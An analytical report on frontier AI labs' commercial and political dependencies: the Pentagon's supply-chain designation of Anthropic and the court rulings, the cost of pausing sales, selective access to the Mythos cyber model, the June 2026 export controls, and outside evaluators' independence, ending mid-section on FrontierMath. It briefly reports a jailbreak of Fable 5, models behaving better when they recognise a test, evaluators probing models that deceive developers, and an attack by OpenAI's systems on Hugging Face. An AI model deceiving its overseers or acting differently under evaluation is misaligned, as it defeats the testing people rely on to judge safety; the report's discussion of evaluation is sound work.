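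The America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* makes the government's case more generally, arguing that a vendor that can withhold critical technology, or attach conditions to it, creates an operational risk even if it doesn't intend sabotage. The customer's fear is hold-up, where a vendor exploits a customer's dependence to change the terms. An army that has built its planning around Claude, for example, would be in a weak position if Anthropic did this in the middle of a war.

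### Threats against Anthropic and the Pentagon's own reliance on Claude

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February 2026, praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities", and gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the department's terms. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk and stop it from working with the department, its partners or any other agency. Alternatively, he might get Claude without the restrictions by using the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what national security requires. That would treat Claude as essential, even though the supply chain designation would treat it as too dangerous to use.

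Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology. Hegseth then banned defence contractors from doing business with Anthropic, even business unrelated to the military.

The ban on contractors threatened Anthropic far more than the loss of the department's own orders. The agreement was worth at most $100 million a year, roughly 1 percent of Anthropic's annual revenue rate at the end of 2025. But Anthropic told the appeals court that it could lose contracts worth hundreds of millions or billions of dollars, according to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The department was a fairly small customer, but it could do that much damage because, unlike a bank or a car maker, it could make other customers leave too. The government can also regulate its suppliers,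 as it did in June with an export-control order against two Anthropic models.

The department's reliance on Claude limited its options. It could not stop using the model immediately, so it allowed up to 180 days to remove it. It also required Anthropic to keep supplying Claude for up to six months while forbidding contractors to use it, a contradiction that Anthropic pointed out in court. Hegseth had said that the department had many other vendors to choose from. That may have been true over the following year, but those vendors were of little immediate help.

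A customer that needs several months to switch suppliers has more reason to force its existing one to give way than a customer with a good replacement ready. This may explain why Hegseth threatened to compel Anthropic as well as to ban it.

The government's reliance on Claude also weakened its legal case. The department kept negotiating after the ban and told Anthropic "we are very close here". By August the government was discussing work with Anthropic on the company's new model, Mythos. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California concluded that these actions were inconsistent with a genuine fear that Anthropic would sabotage its own software.

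### Two rulings on the supply-chain designation

The department had used two procurement laws, so Anthropic challenged it in two courts. On 27 August the California court ruled largely in Anthropic's favour. It found that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against Anthropic for its public criticism, and had not given the company the required chance to respond. It also found that Anthropic did not meet the first law's definition of a supply chain risk. By then the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other model whose workings people cannot fully inspect. The court stressed that the department's freedom to choose any AI vendor did not allow it to punish one in this way.

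The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, reached the opposite result under a broader law from 2018. It had already refused in April to suspend the designation, which it described as a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company". At the hearing in May, Judge Neomi Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. The same objection would apply to any model that replaced Claude.

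On 25 September the D.C. Circuit upheld the designation by two votes to one. The majority held that the 2018 law covers the risk of anyone manipulating a product so that it stops working as the customer needs, whatever the motive. Anthropic had argued that it had no back door or remote switch. The judges answered that the company shapes Claude's behaviour when it trains each new version, and that the department could not use AI systems "trapped in amber", as Bot Mutiny reported. They accepted that Anthropic's advocacy was protected speech, but found that the department had excluded the company for refusing a contract term.

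Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that the law was aimed at deception and sabotage, not at a contractor that openly enforces restrictions the government dislikes.

The two rulings leave Claude excluded from the department's systems, including those that contractors run for it, but the California court set aside the wider ban on doing business with Anthropic. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the majority had given the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026), Morse thinks the full court will probably agree, because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. The case was still open in November.

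Anthropic has kept both limits throughout despite the threats, but the threats made that decision commercially riskier. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company warned investors that the dispute could lead customers to delay purchases or demand extra protection in their contracts, however the case ends. The department lost a model it had wanted to keep and has still not obtained the terms it asked for.

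### What would a pause in sales cost Anthropic?

A developer that finds a dangerous fault in a model might need to stop selling it. The developer's need for revenue could discourage this even if no partner objected. Anthropic told investors that it "must grow our customer base and expand revenue rapidly" to meet its commitments, according to Kahn.

If Anthropic stopped all sales for three months, it would lose about $17 billion of revenue at its third-quarter pace. At full delivery, it would still owe SpaceX $3.1 billion a month, or $9.3 billion for the quarter. Payments on all its commitments average about $17.4 billion a quarter in the year to September 2027. This estimate is inferred from Anthropic's published figures, and Anthropic has not issued one itself.

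Fixed contracts make a pause more expensive because the developer must keep paying for compute during the pause. In the third quarter, Anthropic had $17.0 billion in sales and spent $9.9 billion on compute and infrastructure. If it could have stopped that spending, a quarter without customers would have left it $7.1 billion worse off. With the spending fixed, it would have been $17.0 billion worse off.

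A pause could also delay the $30 billion that Google can tie to revenue targets, though nobody outside the companies can say whether one lost quarter would make the developer miss them. Amazon's later investment is tied to capacity instead, so it might continue as planned.

Anthropic could pay these large sums from the $131.9 billion it held before its share offering. Even if it lost three months of sales and Google withheld the full $30 billion, it could meet its commitments for those months, pay its staff and keep most of its reserves. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, adds that the company has spent very little of the money it has raised and had a positive cash flow of $3.9 billion in the first half of 2026. A pause in a few years could be harder to afford, because the fixed payments will be larger and the reserves may be smaller.

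During a pause in sales, Anthropic could move the machines that serve customers to research instead of leaving them idle. Serving customers cost it $2.4 billion in the first half of 2026, according to Kahn, only about a quarter of its bill for compute and infrastructure. Most of the rest presumably went on research and training. The extra machines would help if Anthropic used them to find and fix the fault. If it used them to train a more capable model, it could have a larger safety problem after the pause than before.

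Customers are probably a bigger worry than suppliers, because some who switched to another model during a three-month halt would not come back. A complete halt is an extreme case. If Anthropic instead delayed one new model by a month and continued to sell its older ones, it would lose some growth but keep most of its income.

Smaller safety decisions, such as enforcing a usage policy, also cost money. Anthropic estimated in its prospectus that customers who had violated its usage policy provided 5 to 7 percent of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, or about $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion. Strict enforcement would put some of that revenue at risk, though the estimate does not show that Anthropic was slow to enforce its policy.

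Anthropic's investors have few formal means of stopping a pause, since the founders and the Long-Term Benefit Trust control the company. As a public benefit corporation, Anthropic must also balance shareholders' financial interests against its stated public purpose and the interests of the people its conduct affects. This protects a decision to pause from a hostile shareholder, but it does not ensure that anyone will decide to pause. Mowshowitz regards the trust as a decent governance body but not a safety body, and points out that the founders and employees together can overrule it.

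Partners might even want a developer to delay a release for safety reasons. A cloud provider that resells Claude would have to answer to a hospital if the model leaked its records, and Musk claims to have inspected Anthropic's safety work before renting compute to it. But there is no public case of a supplier persuading a frontier lab to delay a release, and suppliers that depend on a developer's growth have a reason to hope a delay won't be needed.

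Financial pressure is a plausible influence, but nobody has documented a safety decision that changed because of fixed payments. Mowshowitz interprets the prospectus to mean that Anthropic will not slow frontier development by itself, because it thinks this would achieve little unless the whole industry did the same. A company with no compute contracts could make the same argument about competitors, so the effect of the contracts is very hard to isolate.

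### Avoiding a conflict before it starts

A partner's influence is hardest to detect when a developer restrains itself, because the partner never has to ask for anything. Hegseth told Anthropic that the department's other vendors had never raised Anthropic's concerns about surveillance and autonomous weapons. Those vendors may not have shared the concerns, or they may have kept quiet to avoid annoying a large customer. An outsider could not tell which from their silence.

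After the designation, they have more reason to stay silent. Henderson warned in her dissent that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk being designated a threat too. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California listed the chilling of speech among the effects of the government's actions. Those actions could plausibly also affect how another developer restricts its models, but nobody has shown that they have.

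Investors might produce a similar caution. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic used its prospectus to play down both the danger of AI and its own willingness to make real sacrifices for safety, so that it would sound like a normal company. Nolan, by contrast, was struck by its warning that the technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", because few companies selling shares say this. Both may be right, since a company can disclose an enormous risk, as its lawyers would probably advise, and still avoid telling shareholders how much profit it would give up to reduce it.

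Better evidence would have to come from inside the companies, for example from drafts that a developer softened before a contract renewal, or from staff who dropped a proposed restriction because of a particular customer. Such records rarely become public. The emails between Amodei and Michael became public because Anthropic refused the department's terms and then sued. If Anthropic had accepted "all lawful uses" in the autumn of 2025, outsiders would probably have seen only the announcement of a new contract.

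## What do customers accept in return for early access, and what happens when access is withdrawn?

A developer can choose its customers most freely when no rival sells anything comparable. Anthropic was briefly in that position in April 2026. Its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, could find and exploit security flaws in software better than all but the most skilled people. Anthropic chose to offer it only to selected organisations, under a programme called Project Glasswing.

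### Who got Mythos Preview and on what terms

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) names eleven launch partners besides Anthropic. They are the three largest cloud providers (AWS, Google and Microsoft), the chip companies NVIDIA and Broadcom, the security and networking firms CrowdStrike, Cisco and Palo Alto Networks, Apple, the bank JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Five of the eleven partners (AWS, Broadcom, Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA) supply or finance Anthropic. That is weak evidence of favouritism, because much of the world's software runs on their products and almost any sensible list would include them. Still, a smaller cloud provider might wonder how it could have qualified.

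Partners could use the model to find and fix weaknesses in their own systems and in open-source software, whose code anyone can read and reuse. Anthropic expected uses such as penetration testing (simulating an attack to see where it gets through). The partners' reporting duties were light, as they would share information and best practices with each other "to the extent they're able". Anthropic promised to publish within 90 days what it had learned.

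Anthropic also committed up to $100 million in usage credits. After the preview, participants would pay $25 per million tokens (fragments of text) they sent to the model and $125 per million it produced. If Anthropic had divided the credits equally among the first 50 or so organisations, each would have received about $2 million. An organisation that kept up the same usage would then have had to pay about $2 million itself.

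The price has fallen. In June, Anthropic offered partners an upgrade to Mythos 5 at $10 and $50, and *Claude Mythos 5.2* gives a starting price of $8 and $40 for the current version. The same number of tokens would now cost about $640,000. So far, Anthropic has not used the partners' reliance on Mythos to raise its price, whereas provider A did in the earlier worked example.

On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 organisations from more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing. According to its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), the company chose organisations whose code could cause a catastrophe if successfully attacked. For most of them, it estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Each organisation had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before starting.

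### The value of a head start

In about two months, the first partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws, which they could repair before criminals had a similar tool. Many also built the model into their daily work, using it to write patches and check new code before release. A competitor that joined in June had to learn to do the same two months later.

However, their lead over other defenders was probably brief. On 7 May OpenAI opened GPT-5.5-Cyber to vetted defenders of critical infrastructure. A source quoted in Axios' *OpenAI makes its Mythos rival more widely available to cyber defenders* (2026) considered it roughly on par with Mythos. Publicly available models were useful too. CyberScoop reported that customers had used Claude Security, which is built on the public model Opus 4.8, to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks.

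A Glasswing partner that qualified for OpenAI's programme therefore had a good alternative within a month, which limited what Anthropic could demand from it. Partners also needed people to act on what the model found. Anthropic said the bottleneck had moved to verifying, disclosing and repairing flaws, so a company with few security engineers might have gained little more than a long list of ones it could not yet fix.

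### Renewal, confidentiality and criticism

In October, Anthropic moved Glasswing's members into a larger program that security teams can apply to join. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* sets out three tiers.

| Tier | Typical work | Approved users | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Responding to incidents, analysing malware, checking reported flaws | No default limit | Two days |
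| Red Team Access | Authorised penetration testing, writing code that exploits flaws | Up to 75 | Two weeks |
| Specialized Access | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids | Up to 25 | None |

Glasswing's members go into the Specialized Access tier. A large bank that had given Mythos Preview to a hundred engineers would have to choose 25 for that tier and put the rest in other tiers. On Anthropic's own developer platform, an organisation that exceeds its limit loses access in every workspace until it is back within the limit.

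Anthropic may limit or withdraw access at its "sole discretion" if it sees activity that violates its policies. This power is narrower than NVIDIA's right to end early access for any reason, although Anthropic decides what counts as a violation. Members may normally use the programme only to protect their own systems. A security firm needs separate approval for each service it offers to clients, and Anthropic may remove a firm that serves clients without it. A firm that builds a business on that approval is open to hold-up, meaning that Anthropic could use the firm's dependence to demand better terms.

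Anthropic does not mention a duty of confidentiality in its public account of Glasswing, though the partners' contracts may contain one. Even without one, partners have good reason to keep quiet about a flaw until it is repaired, because describing it earlier would help attackers. For many flaws, Anthropic published only a cryptographic hash, a short code it can use later to prove what it knew without revealing the details now. This secrecy also makes it hard for outsiders to learn how many false alarms the model produced or how much staff time it took to check them.

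No public evidence shows that Anthropic has dropped a partner for criticising it. But partners who hope to get the next model early have the same reason to be careful about criticising the company as researchers who hope for more credits. When Anthropic launched its next models in June, it published comments from customers who had tested Fable 5 early. On launch day, the public had little to compare these comments with except Anthropic's own tests. The customers may well have been sincere, but Anthropic chose who got the model early and which comments to publish.

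### Should the developer decide who is protected?

The safety case for restricting Mythos Preview is that a model that finds software flaws for defenders can also find them for attackers. Anthropic expected many other companies to have comparable models within six to twelve months, so a restricted release gave defenders time to repair the most important software first. Some of these repairs also protected people with no access to the model. For example, Mythos Preview found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system used in firewalls, and a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, which many programs use to handle video. The maintainers have fixed both.

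The benefit does not extend to software that only one organisation uses. A regional hospital that wrote its own records system might get a safer version of FFmpeg, but nobody would use Mythos to check the records system. The number of people affected at the hospital would also fall far short of 100 million.

Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) describes the objection that AI companies now help decide which defenders get the best tools. Organisations had spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview. Selective access also let the labs earn money from capabilities they considered too dangerous to sell openly, while both were considering selling shares.

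The safety case justifies restricting the model much better than it justifies letting Anthropic choose who gets access. Anthropic partly conceded this in April, when it suggested that an independent body might eventually be better placed to do such work. The October scheme is an improvement because its criteria are published, individuals can apply for the lowest tier, and rejected applicants can reapply after seven days. Anthropic has also offered $35 million in usage credits to open-source developers, according to ThaiCERT's *Anthropic Expands Access to Mythos 5 AI Model to Strengthen Cyber Defense* (2026). But it reviews every application for Specialized Access together with the US government, so a power company in Brazil would depend on the judgement of a foreign company and a foreign state.

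OpenAI runs a similar programme, Trusted Access for Cyber, which gives defenders who pass its vetting a model that refuses fewer security tasks. OpenAI was initially less selective than Anthropic. Neowin reported that it offered GPT-5.4-Cyber to thousands of developers. It later reserved the least restricted version of GPT-5.5 for defenders of critical infrastructure.

The two companies' approaches have since become more alike. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that these are the same underlying model at the same price. Anyone can use Fable, but its safeguards pass many questions about cybersecurity and biology to weaker models. Vetted organisations can use Mythos, which has fewer of these safeguards. A company outside the programme can therefore now use Anthropic's best model for ordinary work, which it could not do in April, but it does not get the model's full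 help with security and some biological research.

### The European Commission's request for access

The European Union could not get Mythos quickly either, though it asked for access soon after the April launch. In early May Anthropic declined to discuss the model at a hearing with members of the European Parliament and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, reportedly because the invitation came at short notice. Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier then warned that the EU would secure access "if needed" once its AI Office gained enforcement powers in August, according to LaCasse in *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*.

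George Osborne, a former British finance minister who was leading OpenAI's talks with the EU, wrote to the Commission offering the company's own new model. Commission officials planned to visit Anthropic in San Francisco on 28 May, and within days Anthropic agreed to admit ENISA to Glasswing. The two sides still had to settle the conditions. heise online's *Anthropic opens Mythos* relays a report that these included how much access Anthropic would have to EU systems when European bodies used the model. This matters because an agency that uses Mythos to look for its own weaknesses may reveal them to the supplier.

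The American export-control order of 12 June then complicated the talks. On 10 September the Commission confirmed that ENISA was testing Mythos 5, five months after the EU had first learned of the model. Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay* reported that ENISA may use Mythos 5 only for defence and did not receive the newer Mythos 5.1. Techzine's source said that Britain's AI Security Institute, which had tested the original Mythos, did not get 5.1 either.

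The EU could threaten legal action, had a very large market and had access to a rival supplier, but it still waited until September for a version of Anthropic's Mythos that was no longer the latest. Access came about five weeks after the AI Office's new powers took effect, though nothing published shows that those powers led to it. The delay may not have done much harm. Hans de Vries, a former member of ENISA's management board, told the European Parliament in May that companies were already repairing flaws with less sophisticated models. According to *Anthropic gives EU cybersecurity agency access to Mythos 5 AI model* (Newman, 2026), ENISA also had OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Cyber and GPT-6 Astra by September. The Commission and ENISA now plan to have a secure platform for testing advanced models by the end of 2026.

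### Customers that lost access because of their owners

Customers can also lose a model they already use. Three withdrawals by Anthropic since June 2025 had little to do with technical failure.

| Date | Who lost access | Notice | Reason | Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | Windsurf, a coding tool | Under five days | A rival's expected takeover, scarce compute | July 2025 |
| September 2025 | Companies with majority owners in China and other excluded regions | None | Legal and security concerns about the owners | None announced |
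| 12 June 2026 | All users of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | None | A US export-control order | Fable 5 on 1 July, Mythos 5 in stages |

Windsurf's coding tool relied heavily on Claude. In spring 2025 the press reported that OpenAI had agreed to buy Windsurf for about $3 billion. On 3 June Windsurf's chief executive, Varun Mohan, said that Anthropic had cut off nearly all of Windsurf's direct capacity for several Claude models, although Windsurf had wanted to pay for the full capacity. Anthropic's co-founder Jared Kaplan said at a TechCrunch event that it would be odd for Anthropic to sell Claude to OpenAI. He added that compute was scarce and that Anthropic preferred to keep it for lasting partners.

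Windsurf lost its most popular models with less than five days' notice because of a proposed sale to OpenAI. It had to find capacity from other providers or ask users to connect their own Anthropic accounts. The deal collapsed in July. Another start-up, Cognition, bought what remained of Windsurf, and Claude returned to the product.

On 5 September 2025 Anthropic stopped serving any company more than half owned, directly or indirectly, by companies based in regions it excludes, such as China. The rule applies wherever the customer operates, so it could cut off a subsidiary in Singapore that had never misused Claude. Anthropic argued that Chinese law could force such companies to share data or help intelligence services, and that they might use Claude to develop competing models. The Financial Times reported that the rule took effect immediately, and an Anthropic executive told the newspaper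 that the company would lose revenue in the low hundreds of millions of dollars.

That cost makes it more likely that Anthropic's security concerns were sincere, but the change was no easier for customers. A company that depends on Claude now has to consider how a sale of its shares would affect its access. If an investor bought 51 percent of the company, it could lose the model its product runs on, depending on where the investor was based.

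### The export-control order of June 2026

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic launched Fable 5 for general use and Mythos 5 for Glasswing partners. A week earlier it had said that, to its knowledge, no developer had safeguards strong enough for a general release of Mythos-level abilities, but by the launch it considered its own safeguards ready. Three days after the launch, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to both models for foreign nationals, including those living in the United States and those working for Anthropic.

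According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order gave no details of the national security concern. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality immediately, so it disabled Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everyone, including American customers, although the order was about foreigners. The law firm Greenberg Traurig warned in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* that AI companies and their customers might need internal controls on users' nationality.

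The government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers who had found a jailbreak, a way round Fable 5's safeguards. They had got the model to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) states that much weaker models found the same flaws, and that every model Anthropic tested could write the same code. By that account, the jailbreak gave attackers almost nothing new. But the government cleared Mythos 5 for some American organisations only on 26 June, and lifted the controls on 30 June.

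The disruption was smaller than the order's wording suggests. Customers had used Fable 5 for only three days, and Anthropic's other models kept working. *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order* (Constantin, 2026) reports that some Glasswing partners, including Cisco and the industrial security company Dragos, kept the older Mythos Preview. Constantin also wrote that ENISA had been cut off, but the agency was still negotiating and probably had no working access to lose. A similar order against a model that thousands of companies had relied on for a year would do far more damage.

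Early access does not always make partners reluctant to criticise. Amazon had early access to Mythos Preview and a large financial stake in Anthropic, yet its researchers looked for weaknesses in Fable 5 and reported what they found. Amazon can risk annoying Anthropic, though, because Anthropic needs its data centres. A small security firm would now have reason to fear that reporting a weakness could lead the government to shut off the model for everyone, including the firm. Anthropic has since opened a programme for researchers to submit jailbreaks directly to it, which may reduce that fear.

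The model that returned on 1 July also had a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, which Anthropic had trained to block the reported technique. It worked in more than 99 percent of cases but blocked harmless requests more often during ordinary coding. Some customers therefore paid the same price for a less useful model because of a dispute they had no part in.

An ordinary review of a supplier's reliability would have missed all three risks, because Claude's servers were working when Windsurf lost its capacity, when Anthropic excluded Chinese-owned firms, and when the government's order arrived. A customer is also exposed to its supplier's rivalries and problems with the government. A second supplier helps only if the same order would not stop it too, and a European company that replaced Claude with GPT would still depend on decisions made in Washington. The French bank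 BNP Paribas has expanded its partnership with the Paris developer Mistral to prepare for powerful cyber models, heise online reported.

### Government access as leverage over the labs

The US government has similar power over the labs because it can block their sales. An executive order of 2 June 2026 called for a voluntary framework under which the government could examine leading models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaimed any licensing requirement, as Lawfare noted in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). Ten days later, the government imposed the export controls because officials were worried about a model's safeguards.

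When Anthropic announced that the controls had been lifted, it also said it would give the government expanded early access to important new models and their safeguards, with Anthropic staff working alongside the government's testers. It would quickly report significant jailbreaks, share its reports on misuse before publishing them, and provide "a significant compute allocation" for government research. Anthropic's customers usually have to ask for compute and early access, but here it offered both to a party with power over it.

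It is hard to tell how much of this the government obtained through the controls. Anthropic had worked with officials on testing for nearly two years and said the list mixed existing work with new proposals. Fortune (2026) reported that it was unclear what Anthropic had to do to win even the partial clearance of 26 June. But a company with two products off the market has a strong reason to make concessions, and customers could not see what it had agreed to on their behalf. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, called the result a "fragile truce".

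OpenAI also faced pressure, and initially limited GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at the government's request, according to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026). Lawfare's analysis calls the overall result a licensing system in practice. That seems fair, since a lab that refuses a voluntary request has to consider what the government might do next.

Examining a powerful model before release can make it safer, and Anthropic supports giving the government power to block unsafe releases. It objected to a process without clear legal rules, in which it received at most a few hours' warning and no written evidence. In early November the administration was still refusing to release information about the framework, according to The Information, so labs and their customers could not plan around its rules.

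### Changes to price, quotas and data rules

A developer can also make access more expensive or less convenient without ending it. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it included the model in its subscription plans until 22 June. After that, subscribers would have to buy usage credits to keep using it, because Anthropic expected heavy demand and was unsure it had enough capacity. A programmer who sent the model 5 million tokens a day and received 1 million would have gone from paying nothing extra to paying $100 a day at list prices.

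This was a mild withdrawal because Anthropic gave two weeks' notice, explained its reason and let customers keep using the model if they paid. Subscribers got only about three days of the two weeks before the export controls interrupted access. After the model returned, they could spend up to half of their weekly allowance on it until 7 July, and then had to buy credits. Subscribers on Anthropic's larger individual plans can now spend up to half of their weekly allowance on Fable and Mythos combined, while those on the cheaper Pro plan need credits to use Mythos at all.

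Developers who pay by the token, by contrast, now pay less. Fable 5 cost $10 and $50 per million tokens in June, and Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists $8 and $40. A subscriber who looked only at token prices would miss the tighter quota. Competition from OpenAI and Google probably helps keep token prices down, but it may do less to loosen quotas when every supplier is short of chips.

The new data retention rule may have caused some organisations the most difficulty. From June, Anthropic required customers to let it keep everything they sent to or received from Mythos-class models for 30 days, even when they bought access through another company's cloud. Anthropic said it would use the records only for safety, would not train models on them, and would log every time a person looked at them. A law firm that had promised its clients that no supplier would store their documents still had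 to renegotiate with them or stay with an older model. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention* warned that safety monitoring now came close to "potential government visibility".

Anthropic admitted that the rule had harmed its relations with customers, and has since softened it. Eligible customers can use Fable 5.2 without the 30-day storage for now, and Anthropic is developing a system that would run its safety checks on data kept in the customer's own infrastructure. Large customers with strict privacy rules seem to have had enough influence to get an exception. A small firm with the same obligations to its clients may not have that influence.

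## Can safety evaluators and researchers stay independent of the labs whose access and credits they use?

Outside evaluators need a developer's permission to test its unreleased models, and the developer can refuse or limit that permission, or withdraw it after a bad review. Evaluators therefore depend on the labs more than most customers do, even when they take no money from the labs.

### What evaluators need and what labs ask for

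The simplest tests need only a public model and enough money to run it. An evaluator gives the model a set of tasks, such as breaking into a practice network, and records how often it succeeds. But a model may recognise a test and behave better than usual, so evaluators also want to read its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers. They may also need a version without safeguards, to see what the model could do if someone bypassed them. Some dangers depend less on the model than on the company, for example on whether its monitoring covers every copy that staff use. Evaluators can learn about those only from internal documents and interviews.

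Evaluators also need to start early. Apollo Research, which tests whether models deceive their developers, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that testing only the final version of a model misses harm during its development. It gives the example of an attack by OpenAI's systems on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. The problem arose long before outside testing would normally have begun.

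In return, a lab may ask evaluators to keep what they see confidential, let it read their report before publication, and wait to disclose a flaw until the lab has fixed it. It may also choose which of its staff they can talk to and which questions they can study.

Labs have good reasons for some of these conditions. An evaluator with access to unreleased models is a target for thieves. METR (2026), a Californian non-profit that evaluates frontier models, disclosed that attackers stole one of its access keys in March and used a substantial amount of credits. The key worked only for public models, and METR believes that nobody obtained sensitive information, but it treated the theft as a near miss. Labs also have secrets to protect. Anthropic explains in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that some evidence about safety could help malicious actors, and that details of training and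 compute are commercially sensitive.

A lab can also use a clause that protects its training methods to hide an embarrassing result. Readers can't check which the lab has removed, so it's very important that the evaluator can at least tell them something is missing.

### The terms evaluators have accepted

In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI both promised outside evaluators "employee-like access". OpenAI announced its first agreements on 16 November with Apollo, METR, the non-profit Transluce, and Goodfire, a company that studies how models work internally.

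Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the pilot's terms in unusual detail. For six weeks from early December, Transluce's staff will work at OpenAI and examine its tests for deception and similar behaviour. They will see raw chains of thought, many earlier test transcripts and at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally. Transluce accepts no payment, but OpenAI pays for the compute and provides devices and desks. OpenAI must approve each member of the team and decides whether to grant requests for more access.

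Transluce controls the text of its report, with two limits. OpenAI can request the removal of intellectual property and other non-public information, and Transluce cannot publish results about internal-only models. The second limit could matter more, because if Transluce found that an internal model deceived its developers, the published report would omit the finding, although OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee would receive the full version. Transluce is allowed to tell readers if the restrictions affected its conclusions, and it will list the access it requested and what OpenAI refused.

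Apollo Research has a team of six at OpenAI for four months. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the arrangement's publication terms. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what it learns from an employee only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls this right to explain its conditions and limits essential to the pilot.

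Researchers outside OpenAI's safety programme told NPR that the programme fell well short of what was promised (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees and none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for such work exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Transluce itself states that its access is not comparable to an employee's.

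Goodfire's main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, who will use its findings to improve their models, and Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks much like contract work. He also cites a report by The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion. Goodfire reportedly declined, which is a point in its favour, but a company whose client might buy it still has a conflict of interest. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes rules on disclosing conflicts and cooling-off periods.

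Government institutes don't need money from the labs. The UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) are both publicly funded and have tested models before release under voluntary agreements.

| Evaluator | Main source of money | What labs provide | Control over publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Donors | Access and free usage | Anthropic may redact, and METR may say that it did |
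| Apollo Research | Grants and commercial work | Limited access at OpenAI | OpenAI may request redactions, but not just because a finding is unfavourable |
| Transluce | Non-profit funding | Access, compute and workspace | OpenAI may request redactions, and results on internal-only models stay private |
| UK AI Security Institute | British taxpayers | Early access by agreement | Gives developers feedback and publishes selectively |
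| CAISI | American taxpayers | Early access by agreement | Gives developers feedback and publishes selectively |

Public funding doesn't guarantee access to models. Britain's institute reportedly had no access to Mythos 5.1. CAISI could publish a critical study of the Chinese company DeepSeek in 2025 without asking permission, because DeepSeek lets people download its models. CAISI also belongs to the Commerce Department, which promotes American industry, so independence from labs would not make it independent of politics.

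METR announced in August 2026 that it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months. It could probably buy the usage it now gets free, but not access to unreleased models.

### Free credits and the terms of service

Most academics have no inside access to AI labs. They study public models, often on free credits, and cost is an obstacle. Running a model 20 times on each of 500 tasks, with 20,000 tokens of output per attempt, produces 200 million tokens. At the current price of Claude Fable 5.2, that would cost $8,000, excluding input. OpenAI's Researcher Access Program has offered up to $1,000 of credits, valid for a year, so a study of this size would need several grants or a cheaper model.

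Anthropic has offered free usage for research on AI safety and alignment (making models pursue the goals their developers intend). Its separate science programme requires recipients to give interviews and let the company use their names in advertising. A researcher about to publish a critical paper may find it awkward to appear in the company's publicity.

Researchers who use credits are usually bound by the same terms of service as those who pay full price. OpenAI forbids users to bypass its safeguards or to use its models' output to develop competing models, and Anthropic has similar rules. A researcher who wants to measure how easily people can bypass safeguards therefore has to break the rules, unless the lab makes an exception.

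A lab can put pressure on researchers without suing them, by threatening to withdraw their access. In September 2024 Ars Technica reported that OpenAI had sent such threats to people who tried to get its new o1 model to reveal its hidden reasoning. One recipient was Marco Figueroa, who managed programmes at Mozilla that reward people for finding flaws in AI systems. OpenAI had said it hid the reasoning partly for commercial reasons, since competitors could have trained their own models on it. But the reasoning would also help a researcher judge whether a model was deceiving its users.

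A suspended account can end a doctoral student's project halfway through. The lab may not know that it has suspended a researcher, because automated misuse detection can't easily distinguish research on misuse from actual misuse.

### FrontierMath

In November 2024 Epoch AI launched FrontierMath, a collection of very hard, unpublished mathematics problems for testing AI models. Leading models could solve fewer than 2 percent of them. The next month OpenAI announced that its new model, o3, had scored just over 25 percent, as Fortune (2025) reported. Epoch did not disclose that OpenAI had funded the benchmark until after that announcement.

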